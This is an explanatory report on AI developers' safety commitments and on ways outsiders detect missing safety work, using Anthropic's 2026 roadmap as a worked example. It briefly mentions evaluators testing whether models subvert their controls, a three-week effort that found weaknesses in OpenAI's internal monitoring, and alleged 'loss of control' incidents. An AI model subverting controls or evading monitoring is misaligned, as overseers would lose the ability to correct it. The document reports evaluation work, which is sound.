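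Anthropic's critics also object to its Frontier Compliance Framework, the thinner document it wrote to comply with SB 53. Gallagher says it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin adds that it contains no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Gallagher expects any audit to find that Anthropic followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

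The second, thinner document probably made little difference to the pause promise. Johnston describes the law as letting a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the promise lawfully even if the full policy had been its official plan. The second document matters more for promises that remain in the full policy, because breaking one of those may have no legal consequence.

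A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that the company's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Because the document says "may", OpenAI could skip an assessment at some stage without clearly breaking a promise.

In autumn 2026 Calvin put version 3.0 and the compliance framework on a list of nine decisions that made him doubt what Anthropic stands for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53, strict filters on biological information and a delay to its Mythos model. The blogger thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were large, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. Calvin works at Encode, which was founded by Sneha Revanur, one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, so his criticism and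 the institute's are not fully independent.

Anthropic has kept at least one promise it made shortly before the rewrite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It prepared one for Claude Opus 4.6 and published an "external-facing version", which shows outsiders that the work was done but not what the company left out.

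### What regulators did, and what changed again

None of the developers seems to have faced a penalty for these cases by December 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast 1 came out before SB 53 took effect, so only voluntary promises applied. The strongest official action of the year came in June when, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of its release. The government can evidently stop a release quickly, but the order did not enforce any developer's safety framework.

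Anthropic kept revising its policy. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 on 2 April, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the latest changes, including new thresholds for models that can automate AI research and for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to what Anthropic may leave out of its public reports. A new threshold can be stricter or looser than the old one, so the number of revisions doesn't show whether the policy is getting stricter. Anthropic had not restored its promise to pause when it delayed its next model in November, so no rule required the delay.

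In November 2026, Amodei proposed legally requiring every developer to assess the risks of alignment, monitoring and security before starting to train a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Mathur. His proposals would also give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They would answer Kaplan's objection, because rivals would face the same duties, and would cover the internal use at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

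The critics also want binding rules, but they don't trust Anthropic to write them. An earlier draft bill that the company shared with Congress, and which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that the bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

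## How missing safety work is detected

Critics of AI developers found most of the lapses above by comparing what a company had promised with what it later published. The same method works for drugs, pesticides and government committees, and a basic version needs little more than a spreadsheet.

### The basic procedure

1. Copy the promise word for word, with its date, its due date and the name of whoever made it. Save the page, because companies and agencies edit and delete pages.
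2. List every place where the result should appear, such as a trial register, a regulator's database, a journal, a system card or a set of minutes. Search each one and note the date of the search.
3. Classify the promise as done, late, replaced by other work, or no trace. If it is done, note whether an outsider has seen the result or only the promiser has reported it.
4. Ask the promiser whether the work started, when it finished and where the result is. Record the answer, or the lack of one.
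5. Repeat the search at fixed intervals, and log every change to the wording or the due date along with the reason given.

The first step limits what the later steps can find, because a plan to "publish more in the future" has no deadline to miss, unlike a promise to publish a report by 1 October. The fourth step sometimes needs repeating. For example, Google gave a fuller answer about Deep Think when the Midas Project asked a second time.

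### Public registers of studies

A commitment register is a dated public list of promised studies, made before anyone knows the results. The best known in medicine is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the NIH runs. US law requires sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must usually post results within a year of the trial's main completion date.

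Researchers at the University of Oxford built the FDAAA TrialsTracker, named after the 2007 law. It reads the register automatically and lists the trials whose results are overdue. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in The Lancet in 2020 that results had come due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted them on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%.

The tracker misses trials that were never registered, and many of the studies the FDA requires are animal or laboratory tests, which don't belong in the register. It also relies on the completion date the sponsor enters, so a slow trial like the one for Tavneos doesn't become overdue as long as the sponsor keeps postponing that date. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions of each entry, so readers can compare them to see whether the date has changed.

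Since 2021, the European Union has required companies to notify EFSA of new food and pesticide studies, and laboratories in the EU must separately notify the agency of studies that companies commission from them. When a company applies for approval, officials can compare its dossier with both sets of notifications. If a notified study is missing without a good reason, the application is invalid, and the company faces a six-month delay after it supplies the study. This should catch a study that a company commissioned but left out because it disliked the results, though it won't catch studies that nobody commissioned, and a laboratory outside the EU may not have to notify anyone.

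AI developers have no comparable register. Their safety frameworks describe the kinds of tests but don't usually list each planned test with a date. With a register, developers would also gain less by hiding a bad result.

### Comparing two sets of files

Without a register, researchers can compare two organisations' records, as Mie and Rudén did with American and European pesticide files. Erick Turner and colleagues took the same approach to antidepressants in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. Companies seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA their trial results, published or not. Turner's team took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and looked for each one in the journals.

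| The FDA's view of the trial | Journal article agreed | Journal article made it look positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials in the FDA's files. In the journals, 48 of the 51 (94%) looked positive, but in the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 (51%) were positive.

The missing trials were overwhelmingly unfavourable, which is much clearer evidence of bias than the pesticide comparison could give. But these trials tested whether the drugs worked and weren't promised safety studies. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them.

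Checking only whether articles existed would not have caught the 11 misleading ones. Comparing files caught them because somebody read both versions of the result. The method requires one file that is more complete than the other and open to outsiders, and it can't find a study that is in neither. For AI, outsiders rarely have a second file to read. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice send reports on their models to the European Commission, but the full reports aren't public.

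### Statistical signs of missing results

Researchers who have only the published studies can look for signs that others are missing. One method is a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, placed horizontally by the size of the effect it found and vertically by its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect at the top and small ones should scatter widely below, so the dots form a symmetrical upside-down funnel.

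Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure its effect in standard deviations of a symptom score. A trial with 50 patients in each group has a standard error of 0.2, and one with 800 in each group has a standard error of 0.05. To be statistically significant, a chance effect must reach about 0.39 in the small trial but only about 0.10 in the large one. If journals publish only significant results in the drug's favour, every published trial of the smaller size will show a benefit of at least about 0.39, and one side of the funnel plot will be empty.

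A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies. The small trials may have enrolled sicker patients, who had more to gain from treatment. With fewer than about ten studies, the usual tests can't reliably distinguish real asymmetry from chance.

Funnel plots cannot detect studies that never began. If a company cancels half its planned trials without knowing what their results would have been, the remaining trials still form a symmetrical funnel with fewer points. Most of the late studies in the FDA's figures have no final result yet, so this method would miss them.

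### Changes to policies and system cards

AI developers make many of their promises in documents they can rewrite, so part of detecting missing safety work is comparing versions. Anthropic posts several revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a redline, a copy that marks what it added and deleted. It lists no redline for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the promise to pause, so readers have to compare that version with its predecessor themselves. When a company doesn't keep old versions online, the Internet Archive may have saved copies.

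Comparing the old and new wording of a commitment can reveal a moved deadline that the new wording alone would not show. Claude's constitution, for example, is the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old wording, the company set a goal in February 2026 of updating the public copy within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. If Anthropic revised the document on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 July, the public copy would be due on 30 May under the first wording and on 29 September under the second. The second rule is defensible, because a draft that never shapes a model in use matters less to the public.

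System cards can be compared in the same way, by listing the tests in one card and looking for them in the next. Adler did this with OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models. A test can also be dropped for a good reason. Once models get nearly every question right, the test can't distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached that point.

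Comparing documents takes little effort, and the evidence is hard to dispute because the company wrote it. But comparison finds only changes in what the company chose to write down, so it misses cases where a developer leaves a promise in every version of its policy and still doesn't do the work.

### Scoring companies against a rubric

A rubric turns a vague promise into questions that researchers can answer the same way for every company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises that AI companies first made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports its safety evaluations and whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders.

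The researchers answered the questions for 16 companies, producing 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had taken the step described in the question. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

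Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this promise as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% matches the scores it describes. Three companies scored two points out of three and none scored all three, so the other two companies with any points must have scored one each. That adds up to eight of 48 possible points, or 17%.

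A zero means that the researchers found no evidence of the work, which the company may still have done. This matters most for security, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. A point can also mean very little. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues say the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

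The ranking at the top is fragile because OpenAI leads Anthropic by only 3.3 percentage points, the value of a single item, and the two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of items. Two people who each awarded points at random to 53% of items would agree on about half, so the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. The gap between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and the other ten companies is much more reliable. The members averaged 74% and the others 41%.

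The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. For its 2025 editions, a panel of outside reviewers gave letter grades based on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The reviewers for the July 2026 edition could therefore mark xAI down for thresholds that didn't bind it, whereas a yes-or-no checklist would have given it a point for having thresholds. But a different panel might give different grades, and readers can't easily trace a C+ back to particular promises. An overall score also combines late work with work that never happened, so anyone looking for a specific missing study has to check the individual items.

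### Documents, lawsuits and insiders

A freedom of information request can produce records or a formal statement that there are none. One such statement showed that nobody could find the biennial reports on childhood vaccines. Only public bodies have to answer these requests, and they can withhold drafts. AI developers and drug companies are exempt, though a regulator may release some of its letters to a company.

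Courts can compel private companies to hand over documents. A shareholder lawsuit brought the first analysis of the Tavneos trial to the FDA's attention, years after the company had replaced that analysis. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on this allegation. If the case goes far enough, OpenAI may have to produce internal test records that no outsider has seen. But lawsuits can take years, a settlement can leave documents sealed, and lawyers look for material that helps their side rather than a complete list of promised work.

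Insiders can spot missing safety work more easily than outsiders because they know which work ought to exist. Kokotajlo could report that Microsoft had skipped the joint safety board because he knew the board was supposed to approve releases. A resignation, such as David Robinson's from OpenAI in October 2026, gives outsiders a reason to ask questions, but they can learn from it what was missing only if the person who leaves says so. Former staff may also have seen only one team's side of a dispute, and confidentiality agreements may restrict what they can say.

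Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell its board promptly. The company "may" also tell the public, so it could follow the policy and still leave outsiders unaware of the breach.

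### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't settle these questions, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety details secret. They want independent auditors to interview staff and examine models' inner workings, training processes, governance records and compute allocation. An auditor with that access could probably determine how much compute OpenAI had used under its 20% promise.

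The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The technology and organisations needed for the top two levels don't exist yet. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and could gain from more demand for it.

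Developers moved towards such access in autumn 2026, after some negotiation. Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

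Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

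OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The assessors get the access each project needs, which can include unreleased model versions, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
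| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's premises.

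Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that its pilot doesn't meet that pledge. The terms support his argument, because OpenAI set access project by project, while METR's access at Anthropic resembles an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilot as supporting a different commitment, the independent assessments it agreed to in the White House accord.

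In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had discovered new weaknesses, which nobody could have found from published documents.

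However, these assessors mostly study how models behave and how well safeguards work. None of the published briefs includes checking whether a developer did everything it had promised, so assessors would find a missing study only if it fell within their project. Anthropic's policy comes closest, requiring a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants to be chosen again a reason to soften its criticism.

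### A worked example: Anthropic's 2026 roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good subject for the basic procedure because it has dated goals, a log of changes and an archive. The company introduced it in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The goals are not hard commitments, though according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The policy requires Risk Reports to cover missed goals, so hiding a miss would breach the policy even though the miss itself would not.

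The table lists every dated goal in Anthropic's roadmap and archive, with its status at the start of December 2026.

| Goal | First due date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Reported done on 29 March |
| Set a follow-up goal on data or announce there would be none | 11 May 2026 | Done on 5 May, with no new goal |
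| List what an isolated research network would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Late; moved to 30 September and reported done |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Reported done |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
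| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Find jailbreaks in-house as well as outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Reported done on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |
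| Make a broad set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |

Anthropic reported finishing six of the first seven goals, all of which had come due. Outsiders can inspect the policy proposals and the announcement about data, but they have to rely on the company's own account for most of the rest. For two of the goals, the log gives only a date by which Anthropic had finished, and that date is slightly after the deadline. The company may have finished on time and updated the page later, so the log doesn't show whether those two goals were late.

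Anthropic postponed its plan for an isolated network ten days before the plan was due. It said it had moved people to the broader security goal and doubted such networks would be feasible within one or two years. The plan was eventually four and a half months late. Anthropic evidently hadn't dropped the project, because by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security because it prioritised other work.

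The goal on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, has better public evidence than most. Anthropic compared its automated system with outside participants on eight questions, using each of three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the humans took weeks or months. But Anthropic has published only a summary and has given no date for the longer account it plans.

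The constitution goal is the clearest shortfall. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Stopping would be reasonable if the check was redundant, but the check may also have been too weak to find problems. Anthropic could test this by planting known conflicts in the data and seeing whether the check found them, but its log contains no record of such a test. The company also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

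After Anthropic retired this goal, the roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas it is supposed to cover. The company says it is considering which goals would work best and will publish more. A later section of the same page still lists the retired work among the goals the company expects to have accomplished by the time AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027.

The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. If the first came out with the new policy on 24 February, the gap was 171 days, just under six months. The third is due by 14 February 2027, so it is not yet late in early December. That report should explain why Anthropic retired the constitution goal. The first yearly third-party review would be due around the same time if the year began with version 3.0.

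### False alarms

A reader who checks only the headline date on a page can mistake a correction for another postponement. A June copy of Anthropic's roadmap, which gives the goals as of 5 May, has a headline target of 15 September for the isolated network. Anthropic corrected this as a typing error in July, and by August the headline target was 30 September. The log entry for 5 May had already given that date.

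Extensions cause a similar problem, because a company may be late by the original date but on time by the revised one. Both facts are worth recording. An outsider who sees that the FDA has labeled a study "delayed" should check for an extension before accusing the company of ignoring a deadline.

Whether a review is late also depends on how its deadline is worded. Anthropic's policy for full external reviews says that it will ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. This doesn't necessarily breach the policy, because the 30 days run from when the reviewer receives the report, the policy requests public comment rather than requiring it, and a full review is required only for certain reports.

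The most serious false alarm is to treat an unpublished test as one that developers never ran. Suppose developers promise 100 tests and run 90, and 80% of the tests they run leave some public trace. A search will find no trace of 28 tests, of which developers skipped 10 and ran 18 without publishing them. An accusation that the work never happened would be wrong in nearly two-thirds of those cases. If 98% of completed tests left a trace, only about 12 tests would lack one, and the accusation would be right about 85% of the time.

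A search can also give false reassurance. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Anyone who checked Anthropic's published policies during those months would have recorded the safeguard as in place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the company's candour as a moderately good sign, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check for such omissions by reading the report, but METR's staff inside the company may be able to.
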